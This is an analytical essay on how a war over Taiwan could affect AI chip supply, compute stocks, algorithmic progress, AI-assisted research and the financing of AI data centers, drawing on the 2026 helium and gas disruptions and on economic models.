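South Korea imports the coal and gas behind 54 percent of its electricity, according to New Energy World's *As Middle East gas supply disruption bites, South Korea pivots* (2026). Most of the rest comes from nuclear plants and renewables, which could keep chip plants running if the government cut power to other users. The law requires only nine days of gas stocks, but Kumagai and Lee (2026) reported in March that reserves were well above that. Australia is the largest gas supplier, with 31.4 percent in 2025, and its tankers could go east of the Philippines to stay farther from Taiwan. Korea's western ports face China across the Yellow Sea, so Busan, in the southeast, would be safer to reach. HBM is light and valuable enough to export by air.

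American bases make South Korea and Japan possible targets. Camp Humphreys, the largest US base overseas, is in Pyeongtaek, the same city as Samsung's biggest chip complex. Even missiles that hit only the base could cut power to the plants or drive away their workers.

Japan would find it hard to stay out of the war, because American forces would want to fight from bases in Okinawa and elsewhere in the country. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said in November 2025 that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, the legal condition for using force in support of an ally. South Korea has stronger reasons to hold back, since it must also deter North Korea. If it kept American forces on its territory out of the fighting, its memory plants would probably survive. China could still threaten to withhold chemicals if South Korea kept supplying American chip companies.

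### The helium and gas interruption of 2026

The war in Iran tested how chipmakers cope with a shortage of helium, which has no good substitute. They blow it over the back of a wafer during etching to carry away heat. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply until it halted production on March 2, after Iranian drone attacks (Chan, 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*). Liquid helium keeps for only 35 to 48 days in its shipping containers before it warms and starts to escape. About 200 of these containers, worth around $1 million each, were stuck in the Middle East.

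South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar in 2025, according to TrendForce. Taiwan may have been more exposed, since nearly 88 percent of its rare-gas imports came from Qatar that year, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*).

Estimates of helium stocks varied widely. A helium consultant quoted by Tom's Hardware said chipmakers could store about six weeks' worth. TSMC reported having more than two months' supply, and suppliers cited by Firstpost said Samsung and SK Hynix had four to six months' worth.

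Chip plants kept running after Qatar's helium supply was cut off. *The Iran War's Helium disconnect update* (Hutcheson, 2026) found no measurable effect on chip sales or production after ten weeks. Hutcheson had predicted this in March and so had a stake in the answer, but later reports agree. At the end of July, *Asian chipmakers' shift to US helium raises concentration risk* (Wang, 2026) reported no broad disruption in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan. In November, with Qatar's supply still cut off after eight months, a chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had heard of no plant closures. Even by the highest estimate, stocks would have run out by then, so chipmakers must have replaced much of the lost supply.

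They did so mainly by buying from the United States, which became the top source for all three countries, according to *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). Korea also turned to Russia. Recycling helped too. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, and raising recovery from 80 to 90 percent halves the amount a plant has to buy. Spot prices doubled within three weeks, but helium is a small part of a chip's cost. The American foundry GlobalFoundries expected to lose only about half a percentage point of profit margin.

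Korea got through the loss of Qatari gas in a similar way. Iranian attacks knocked out 17 percent of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas (Al-Monitor, 2026), but Qatar supplied only about 14 percent of Korea's imports. The state gas company said it could cope at least until the end of the year, according to Financial News (2026), which expected higher prices more than shortages. Korea and Japan also arranged to swap oil and gas, according to The Asia Group.

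Photoresist supplies came closer to being disrupted. Photoresist solvents are made from naphtha, an oil product that normally comes through the Strait of Hormuz. TrendForce (2026) reported that in April Japanese suppliers were warning customers such as Samsung and SK Hynix of disruptions, or preparing to. Asia Business Daily reported that the South Korean government banned hoarding of seven petrochemicals. World DRAM shipments in the third quarter were still slightly higher than a year earlier, so any damage was small.

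Pham and Scholten argue that the chip supply chain breaks if any one upstream supplier drops out. The helium interruption suggests that this claim is too strong when other countries sell the same material and ships can still reach the buyers. The claim remains plausible for HBM and EUV photoresist, because nobody else has enough capacity to replace a lost supplier. Wang's concern about relying on American helium is also weaker in a war with China, because the United States would want Korean memory plants to keep working.

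### Which missing input would stop AI chips soonest?

The table assumes that each supply disappears completely while everything else continues. The times are rough estimates based on stocks, shelf life and how tight each market is.

| Missing supply | Time until AI chip output falls sharply | Main way to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Korean HBM | Weeks to about three months | Micron, then new plants from 2028 |
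| Helium from all sources | Six weeks to six months | More recycling |
| Japanese EUV photoresist | Three to six months | Approving other suppliers, perhaps a year |
| Japanese wafers and packaging film | Several months | Other wafer makers; little alternative for film |
| Chinese gallium, germanium and rare earths | Probably a year or more | New refineries |
| Chinese transformers and batteries | No direct effect | Other manufacturers |

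The loss of Korean HBM is the greatest danger because HBM is added at the last stage of production and buyers already use nearly all of the supply. Losing it would cut AI chip output by about four-fifths within a few months. A total loss of helium might cut output almost as fast, but it is unlikely while the United States, the largest producer, is supplying its allies, so a loss of EUV photoresist is the more realistic second danger.

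Losing Taiwan's packaging plants would stop output sooner than any loss in the table, and would change how much those losses mattered. If only a tenth of packaging capacity survived, a month's normal supply of HBM would last ten months. Losing South Korea's supply as well would then do most of its harm during rebuilding, when new packaging plants in Arizona could be ready to run but short of memory.

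## How much AI progress could continue on chips already installed

AI labs could still train models and run experiments on the chips they already had while chip production recovered. How much progress they would lose depends on how much progress has relied on growing compute, which researchers disagree about.

### The arithmetic of a cutoff

Suppose installed compute S grows by a factor g each year. Last year's additions then make up about 1 − 1/g of the stock. If a share d of the chips fails over the next year and deliveries fall to a fraction f of last year's, the stock becomes

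S(1 − d) + fS(1 − 1/g)

Take a starting stock of 100, with g = 2.5, d = 5 percent and f = 15 percent. Last year's additions were 60, so this year's come to 9. Failures remove 5, and the year ends with 104 instead of the 250 that peacetime growth would have brought. Peacetime growth would have passed 104 early in the year, so the stock is behind by

ln(250/104) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.96 years

The growth factor in this example matches the newest estimate, from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026), that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. The total stock has grown slightly faster than sales. It tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. Using 2.6 or 3 in the formula still gives a lag of 0.96 years,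 because faster growth widens the gap but would also close a gap of any given size sooner.

The size of the cut in deliveries matters more. The table keeps g at 2.5 and d at 5 percent and holds deliveries at a constant reduced level for two years.

| Deliveries, as a share of the last prewar year's | Stock after one year | Lag | Stock after two years | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 1.06 years | 90 | 2.11 years |
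| 15 percent | 104 | 0.96 years | 108 | 1.92 years |
| 50 percent | 125 | 0.76 years | 149 | 1.57 years |
| 100 percent | 155 | 0.52 years | 207 | 1.20 years |

Even if chip deliveries held at the prewar level, labs would fall half a year behind in the first year, because the peacetime path requires 2.5 times as many new chips each year as the year before. If only about a tenth of finished chips could be supplied without relying on Taiwan, the first two rows of the table apply, and each year of cutoff would set labs back by about a year of compute growth.

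The lag would not start at once, because some chips are always waiting to be installed. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. If installation takes one or two quarters, only 12 to 16 million of them were running. After a cutoff, data centers could keep adding chips for perhaps three to six months. The backlog may be smaller now, since the cloud company CoreWeave had cut its installation time from about three months to weeks by late 2025.

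Estimates of how fast chips fail vary widely, partly because technicians can repair many of the failures. An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9 percent. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that 2 to 5 percent of the hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed each month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. If nobody could repair the failed hardware, 22 to 46 percent would be out of service within a year. Large clusters can work around failures as long as they have spares. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a job on about 32,000 processors that spent 95 to 97 percent of its time on useful training. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui (2025) projected from two and a half years of error records that large systems would need 5 to 20 percent spare capacity.

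Even high failure rates would matter less than the lost deliveries. With a failure rate of 9 percent, the stock in the example stays at 100, a lag of one year. Raising the rate to 20 percent reduces the stock to 89 but lengthens the lag only to 1.13 years.

Old chips would also stay in use longer than in peacetime. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that data centers short of power drop old chips once newer ones earn much more from the same electricity. Without newer chips to install, they would have no reason to drop the old ones. A blog post by Goedecke collects signs that the hardware can last. For example, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Shipments from the last two years also make up the large majority of the installed stock.

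### Moving chips from customers to research

AI developers divide their compute between research and development (R&D), which includes training, and inference, which is running finished models for users. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). According to press figures that Epoch AI compiled, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D took about 60 percent of the total.

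A lab that gives a share r of its compute to R&D, and moves a fraction m of the rest there, multiplies its R&D compute by

1 + m(1 − r)/r

Moving half of their inference chips to R&D would raise OpenAI's R&D compute by 50 percent and Anthropic's by 33 percent. Moving all of them would double OpenAI's, an increase equal to about nine months of growth at the peacetime rate. In the worked example, a lab that did this would be two or three months behind the peacetime path after one year of cutoff. After two years it would be 14 months behind, because it could move the chips only once.

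No lab would want to stop serving customers entirely. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so without customers they would lose that kind of income while still paying rent on their chips. Customers would also bid hard for the remaining capacity. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, even with chip supply growing normally. Labs would more likely raise prices, limit free use and move part of their capacity to research.

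The hardware would be less of an obstacle. Much recent training uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Most of that work is inference, which is also how models serve customers, so the chips used for serving are well suited to it.

Labs could also shift compute from other R&D to final training runs, the ones that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that these runs took 9.6 percent of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 percent at the Chinese developer Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its rival MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, training data generation and models that the companies never released. OpenAI could therefore have made its final runs several times larger without new chips. But it would have had to give up experiments, and would have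 lost some of the better methods its next models would need.

Other users have a larger reserve of chips. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's frontier lab and SpaceXAI had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025. If chips take one quarter to install, that was less than half of the compute then running. Companies use much of the rest to recommend posts and advertisements, serve cloud customers or run smaller developers' models. Frontier labs could outbid some of these users, or a government could take the chips for the labs to use.

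Pooling the five labs' own chips would give one developer about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI had. That is more than the factor of 2.5 in *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, the amateur simulation of a merged American company. OpenAI's compute has been growing fourfold a year, so the merger would increase it by as much as about 11 months of growth at that rate. The other four labs would lose their chips, so fewer independent teams would try out ideas.

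The reserve of chips outside the leading labs is shrinking as those labs take a larger share of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two leaders that start with 20 percent of world compute and grow a third faster than the total have about 80 percent after five years. If war began then, they would have few outside chips left to take. But their peacetime growth would also have slowed, because they could no longer grow faster than the industry, so a cutoff would set them back less relative to peace.

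### Better methods on the same chips

Better methods could make up for some of the missing chips. Researchers often multiply algorithmic efficiency by training compute to get a single quantity, effective compute. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Suppose a cutoff froze it while efficiency continued to grow by a factor a each year. Effective compute would then keep this share of its peacetime growth rate:

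ln a / (ln a + ln 5)

Estimates of a vary widely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list figures from 3 for pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text, to 10 for the whole training process. These figures imply that labs would keep 41 to 59 percent of their peacetime pace. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates of 4 to 8, with error ranges that run from 1 to 10.

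Algorithmic progress is large enough to worry people who want to stop AI development. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a cap on the size of training runs. They would also restrict research on algorithms, because AI could otherwise keep improving under the cap.

The main dispute is whether efficiency would keep growing at all once compute stopped growing. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made pretraining about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated the source of that gain. They removed innovations from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Together, the removed innovations accounted for less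 than a tenfold gain. Based on other papers, they estimated that the innovations they had not tested would contribute less than another tenfold.

Most of the remaining gain came from two changes that help more as compute grows. The first was the move from LSTMs, an older design, to the transformer, the basis of today's language models. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The second was a better rule for how much training data to use for a model of a given size. When the results are extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could trace.

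On this account, much of the apparent progress from new ideas came from a few ideas whose benefits grew with compute. If so, pretraining efficiency improved by only 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times at frontier scale. At those rates, a lab that could not add compute would keep 20 to 36 percent of its peacetime pace.

The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. The largest models in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, tiny by current standards, so the result for 2023 relies on a very long extrapolation. The study also covers only pretraining and ends before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another possible explanation, which Cunningham and colleagues point out, is that researchers may have developed methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If the supply of new chips were cut off,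 researchers would have a strong incentive to look for methods that get more out of a fixed amount of compute, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

Finding new methods also takes chips, because researchers have to test their ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model around this. Efficiency A improves at a rate that depends on the compute E available for experiments:

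dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If E grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore eventually halves the growth rate of efficiency. If compute stops growing, efficiency growth slows toward zero.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation group METR. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. They project that even the slower compute growth OpenAI expected from about 2028 would delay a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. A wartime cutoff would slow compute growth much more.

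Efficiency gains would slow gradually, however. In the simplest case, λ and β both equal 1. If efficiency was tripling each year before the cutoff and experimental compute was then frozen, methods would be 2.1 times as efficient after one year, 3.2 times after two and 4.3 times after three, compared with 3, 9 and 27 times in peacetime. On this model, a cutoff would do little harm to algorithmic progress at first but a great deal if it lasted.

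Whitfill and colleagues treat experimental compute as the only input in their main model, leaving out researchers, and they acknowledge that this choice is contestable. Recent progress also fits poorly with a strict link to compute. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests of AI models, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year. As far as outsiders can tell, training compute grew no faster than before. Reasoning seems to have more than doubled the pace of progress, although labs needed plenty of compute to develop and run it.

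These pieces give a rough estimate for a lab in the worked example, assuming it splits its compute evenly, as OpenAI did, and moves half of its inference chips to R&D at the start.

- In the first year its R&D compute rises by 56 percent. Its methods become 2.7 times as efficient if progress depends on experiments as in the simplest case, or three times if progress does not depend on compute. Effective compute grows at 53 to 57 percent of the peacetime rate.
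- In the second year R&D compute rises by only 4 percent, and methods become between 1.65 and three times as efficient. The rate falls to between 20 and 42 percent.

Over the two years, the lab would make about as much progress as it would in nine to twelve months of peace. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, it would make less. The estimate also assumes that the lab keeps its staff, power and data centers, and that the military does not take its chips.

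### AI that does AI research

The trends behind that estimate come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research, but AI now does a growing share of it. In a survey for Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, the company's researchers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who collect these figures, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

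Other measures depend less on people's impressions of their own work. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for the previous year's models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. In October, Epoch AI found that its researchers' use of coding agents, valued at market prices, was doubling roughly every month.

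Heavy use of AI does not show that it can replace researchers. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on a well-defined optimization problem, but they still fail at most complex debugging. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Epoch studies AI rather than training models, so this is only indirect evidence about what happens inside a lab.

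Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress if outside inputs, such as human labor and training compute, stopped growing. A chip cutoff would nearly create those conditions. In their model, better AI raises research productivity, which improves algorithms, which makes the next AI better. The loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent.

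They estimate the actual figure from two Claude models released between February 2025 and mid-2026. The newer one scored 16 points higher. Even if research became four times as productive over that period, the gain per point is

4^(1/16) − 1 ≈ 9 percent

This is well short of the threshold, even though it starts from a productivity figure that is probably too high. But it is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the latest gain per point may be larger. On these numbers, progress would still fade after a cutoff, but AI would make it fade more slowly.

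If the loop becomes stronger, a late enough cutoff might matter much less, because labs could run AI researchers on the chips they already had, and each improvement in efficiency would let those chips do more research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of compute. In the model, better technology raises the amount of AI research each chip can do and reduces the share of tasks that only people can perform, so research can speed up without new chips. But the model deliberately leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which a cutoff would cause.

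Automation could also make chips matter more. A cutoff leaves human researchers' work partly intact because they do not run on chips, but once AI does the research, the thinking needs compute as well as the experiments. Ten times as many AI researchers on the same cluster would each have a tenth as much compute for testing ideas, or less, because running the researchers also takes chips. A cutoff would also deprive labs of the hardware best suited to running AI researchers. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so measuring chips by raw compute understates what labs would lose.

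Which argument is right depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this from data on labs' spending on compute and staff. In their first model, compute and research labor were strong substitutes, so AI researchers could keep making progress on limited chips. In their second, which accounts for experiments having to grow with frontier models, the two inputs were strong complements, so more thinking achieved little without more compute. Whitfill and Wu could not determine from the data which model is correct.

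The second model assumes that experiments must keep growing to match larger models. A cutoff would weaken that assumption, because if no lab could train much larger models, existing clusters would remain large enough to test ideas at the frontier. But leading labs spend most of their R&D compute on work other than final training runs, which suggests that they have not found a way to do research with little compute. So compute would probably remain the tighter limit in a war in the next year or two. That could change within a few years if the gain per ECI point rises past 15 percent.

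If progress continued on existing chips, it would favor the country with more of them. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The United States would therefore start with roughly seven times as much compute as China for running AI systems that do research.

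## Market crashes, sanctions and asset freezes as threats to private AI investment

Private spending built the American lead in installed chips, and a war could cut that spending even where chips were still for sale. How much this would add to the slowdown depends on who supplies the money and how they would react to a crash.

### How companies pay for AI now

Much of the private investment in AI comes from four hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts their capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year.

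Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects capital spending by five large technology companies, including Oracle, to pass $800 billion in 2026, up from about $97 billion in 2020. That would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. A one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion, and computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a typical campus.

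Companies are borrowing to pay for part of the AI buildout. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, cites Federal Reserve figures that companies had issued over $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing now makes up about 31 percent of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies. In February, when Google sold a 100-year bond, the Fed's economists were still more worried about stock prices than about tech debt, according to Ma (2026), in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*. By November, the Fed's financial stability report had a separate section on data-center finance.

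Leases let hyperscalers use other people's money to build data centers. A developer builds the data center, a hyperscaler signs a long lease, and the developer borrows against the promised rent. Meta, for example, is paying 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will start renting them in 2028 and 2029. Seven large technology companies have signed over $1 trillion of leases that have not started yet. They have also made over $2 trillion of other commitments, mainly contracts that oblige them to pay whether or not they take the goods and guarantees of equipment's future value. The Fed warns against comparing these totals directly with debt, because it has not discounted the future payments. The Bank of England puts the hyperscalers' total exposure, including debt, at just over $4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate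 Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026).

Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so they depend on the hyperscalers' credit as well as their own. They raise money by selling shares to private investors, and in November Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. Some of their investors are also their suppliers. *美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值* (樊, 2026) describes how chip designers and hyperscalers buy stakes in smaller companies and help finance those companies' chip purchases. A fall in the suppliers' profits could therefore reduce both the equity and the credit available to the labs.

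Capital spending was already straining the four hyperscalers by the fall of 2026. Their free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the previous twelve months, 70 percent less than a year earlier. Alphabet's was negative by $9.1 billion in the third quarter. Amazon's annual figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent on October 29, their worst day ever, although investors were also worried about slower growth in search. Demand for AI was still strong, and Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said it exceeded supply.

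### Two estimates of the economic damage

In February 2026 Bloomberg Economics modeled a war over Taiwan as three shocks, to chips, trade and financial markets. The chip shock removes Taiwan's 62 percent share of advanced logic capacity and its 31 percent share of less advanced capacity. China also stops exporting its own simpler chips. Factories that use chips then cut production in line with the shortage, and the model includes the effects on their suppliers.

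The trade shock combines tariffs, a halt in US–China trade and damage to Asian shipping. For each industry, the model uses only the larger of the chip and trade shocks, which avoids counting the same lost production twice. The financial shock is a jump in the VIX, an index of how much investors expect stock prices to swing.

| | War | Year-long blockade |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | −75% outside China | −60% |
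| Output of other chip-using industries | −65% outside China | −30% |
| US–China trade | Stops | 50% tariffs |
| Tariffs between US allies and China | 50% | 25% |
| Jump in the VIX, in standard deviations | 5 | 2 |
| World GDP, first year | −9.6% | −5.3% |
| US GDP | −6.6% | −3.2% |
| China's GDP | −11% | −8.9% |
| Taiwan's GDP | −40% (assumed) | −12.5% |

Both cases last a year so that readers can compare them with other studies. Bloomberg Economics thinks the fighting would more plausibly last a few months and a blockade would end well within the year. The figures are therefore probably too high for short conflicts, unless the chip plants are destroyed.

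The American figure is too low because it omits both a Chinese ban on mineral and magnet exports and a collapse in AI investment. The financial shock in the war scenario is about as large as the one that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when the VIX peaked at less than half its 2008 and 2020 peaks. That seems mild for a war between the world's two largest economies, and Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that the real shock could be bigger.

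The four hyperscalers plan to spend the equivalent of a little over 2 percent of US GDP in 2026. By a rough calculation, a slump in AI investment that halved this spending would directly reduce GDP by about 1 percent at most, and by less in practice because much of the equipment is imported. A stock-market crash could do more damage, since the largest technology companies make up over 30 percent of the S&P 500 and people spend less when their shares fall.

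Mickle reports that McKinsey's confidential 2022 study for the chip industry predicted a worse outcome, with output falling 11 percent ($2.5 trillion) in the US and 16 percent ($2.8 trillion) in China. The study also found that many of the biggest American technology companies had enough chips to operate for several months, but Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks to run out within weeks in a blockade.

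The two American figures are further apart than they look. McKinsey modeled a loss of access to Taiwanese chips, which is closer to Bloomberg's blockade scenario than to its war scenario, so it is fairer to compare McKinsey's 11 percent with Bloomberg's 3.2 percent. Chip inventories cannot explain the gap, because larger inventories should have made McKinsey's first-year loss smaller.

The estimates more likely differ because the studies make different assumptions about how far a shortage spreads. Bloomberg Economics' estimate that a war would cut world GDP by 9.6 percent assumes that factories lose output in proportion to the missing chips. But a car that lacks one chip cannot be sold, so a 30 percent shortage could stop much more than 30 percent of production. When Bloomberg Economics instead assumed that all chip-dependent production would halt, the estimated loss rose to over 15 percent.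 McKinsey may have assumed something in between. Its client also had a reason to welcome a high estimate, since chipmakers were seeking federal subsidies at the time.

An older estimate falls in the same range for the United States but not for China. In 2016, the research organization RAND estimated that a severe year-long war would cut American GDP by 5 to 10 percent and Chinese GDP by 25 to 35 percent, according to Stimson's *Would Anyone "Win" a Taiwan Conflict?* (2024). All three studies project larger losses for China, but none estimates the effect on AI spending.

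### From falling shares to unfinished data centers

Even without a war, disappointing profits could lead to a market fall, tighter credit and less investment, according to the Fed's November report, as described in 信報財經新聞's *聯儲局調查:87%受訪者列AI為突出金融穩定風險*. Hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the Fed began collecting the data in 2013, so many might have to sell at once. The largest American bank groups have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-center developers and related borrowers. Life insurers, high-yield bond funds and private lenders hold the riskier debt.

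Lenders might also refuse to finance sound projects because they could not tell which borrowers were in trouble. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned that hidden exposure can make a selloff worse, "as it is hard to know where risk resides," Lichtenberg reports.

In an ordinary AI bust, customers buy less AI than investors expected, so rents fall and used chips lose value. A war over Taiwan would instead stop the supply of new chips, so the chips already running would probably become more valuable. A lender with a working data center as collateral might be safer than before. Nvidia might also pay little on its guarantees of what used chips will be worth, although it would lose most of its sales. Developers with half-built data centers and no chips to put in them would lose the most.

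The hyperscalers would probably still have cash, because there would be much less equipment to buy. Suppose the five companies in Van Nieuwerburgh's group generate $750 billion a year in operating cash flow, and a war cuts this by a third to $500 billion. Computing equipment accounts for about two-thirds of their $800 billion of capital spending. If none were available, they would spend about $270 billion on buildings, power and everything else, and have $230 billion to spare. The operating cash flow and the size of the fall are assumptions, but fairly large changes to both would not alter the result. During the first year or two, a shortage of chips would therefore limit the largest companies more than a shortage of money.

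Labs that still lose money would be in a weaker position. A crash would close the market for new listings and make private investors cautious just as data center owners raised rents. Charging their own customers more would help, but a lab whose next funding round failed might have to sell itself to a hyperscaler, which would change who controlled the research but not necessarily stop it.

Finance would matter more during the recovery. New chip plants and data centers need investors who are willing to wait years for a return, and investors who had just lost money on empty buildings would demand a higher return. Government funding could replace some of this private investment.

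### Sanctions and frozen assets

The main precedent is Russia. Within days of its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Russia still owned the reserves, but the institutions holding them would no longer let it sell or move them. In response, Russia stopped foreign investors from taking their money out of the country, and it later took control of some foreign companies' local businesses. Hundreds of multinational companies left Russia.

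The same measures against China would affect far more money than they did against Russia, because China's economy is about ten times as large and much more closely tied to world finance. Stimson cites an Atlantic Council estimate that sanctions on Chinese financial institutions by the G7, a group of large rich democracies, could disrupt $3 trillion of trade and financial flows. China has been preparing by buying gold and by settling more of its trade in its own currency, a share that has risen from 13 percent in 2019 to nearly 20 percent. But its controls on moving money abroad limit how far that currency can replace the dollar.

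#### Chinese holdings of American assets

China held about $700 billion of US Treasury bonds in late 2025, a little over 2 percent of the market. If Beijing expected a freeze, it might sell them before attacking, which would push bond prices down and interest rates up. The Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* explains that higher rates reduce the value of the fixed-rate assets that financial institutions hold and can lead them to lend less.

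The Fed could absorb sales on that scale. In spring 2020 it bought over $1 trillion of Treasuries in about a month. A freeze would also stop China from selling whatever it still held. The greater danger is that other governments would decide dollar assets were unsafe for them too, which could keep long-term rates high for years.

Higher interest rates would hurt the strongest AI companies least. The seven largest are on course to owe over $800 billion by the end of 2026. An extra percentage point on all that debt would cost them $8 billion a year, but most existing bonds pay a fixed rate, so at first only new debt would cost more. Smaller cloud companies and developers that must refinance soon would struggle more. Few of these firms or the leading labs appear to depend on Chinese shareholders, partly because the US government screens foreign investment in sensitive technology.

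#### American business in China

China could seize the factories, bank balances and patents that American companies hold there, or ban their products. Apple and Tesla would be badly exposed. The companies that pay for AI data centers have less to lose. China already blocks Google's search engine and Meta's social networks, and Microsoft's president told Congress in 2024 that the country supplied only about 1.5 percent of its revenue.

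Of the hyperscalers, Meta has the most exposed advertising business. Chinese companies, many of them online shops selling abroad, supplied about $18 billion of its revenue in 2024, or 11 percent. Losing that revenue would be painful, but the amount equals only about an eighth of Meta's planned capital spending for 2026. Amazon would lose many Chinese sellers from its marketplace, along with their fees and advertising.

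#### Gulf and Asian investors

Foreign funds are important to the labs. Abu Dhabi's MGX and Japan's SoftBank have invested in OpenAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority and Singapore's GIC have invested in Anthropic. In a war, these funds could stay out of the next funding round, but they could not take back money the labs had already received, because shareholders can only sell their shares to someone else.

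A war might force foreign investors to cut their funding for AI. Bloomberg Economics expects a war to cut Japan's GDP by 14.7 percent and South Korea's by 23 percent in the first year. SoftBank has borrowed heavily to pay for its stake in OpenAI, so a crash could force it to sell assets. Gulf states sell most of their oil to Asia and would earn less if fighting closed Asian ports. They might also need money at home for defense and repairs, especially if Iran or another country attacked them.

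Some money would move to the United States, because investors leaving East Asia would look for somewhere safer and many would probably choose dollars unless the freezes had frightened them. Most of that money would go into government bonds, which could lower borrowing costs generally but would not directly fund data centers.

### AI investment during the Iran war

The war with Iran did not end the AI boom in 2026. In July, about five months after the fighting began, the hyperscalers were planning to spend more than they had planned in January. Fitzgerald collected their guidance for 2026, which the table shows in billions of dollars.

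| | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 140+ (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Excluding Microsoft, whose January figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate, the other three companies' combined spending plans rose about 10 percent between January and July, from $490–520 billion to $545–570 billion. Some of the increase probably reflects higher prices, especially for memory, so the amount of computing power they were buying may have risen by less than 10 percent.

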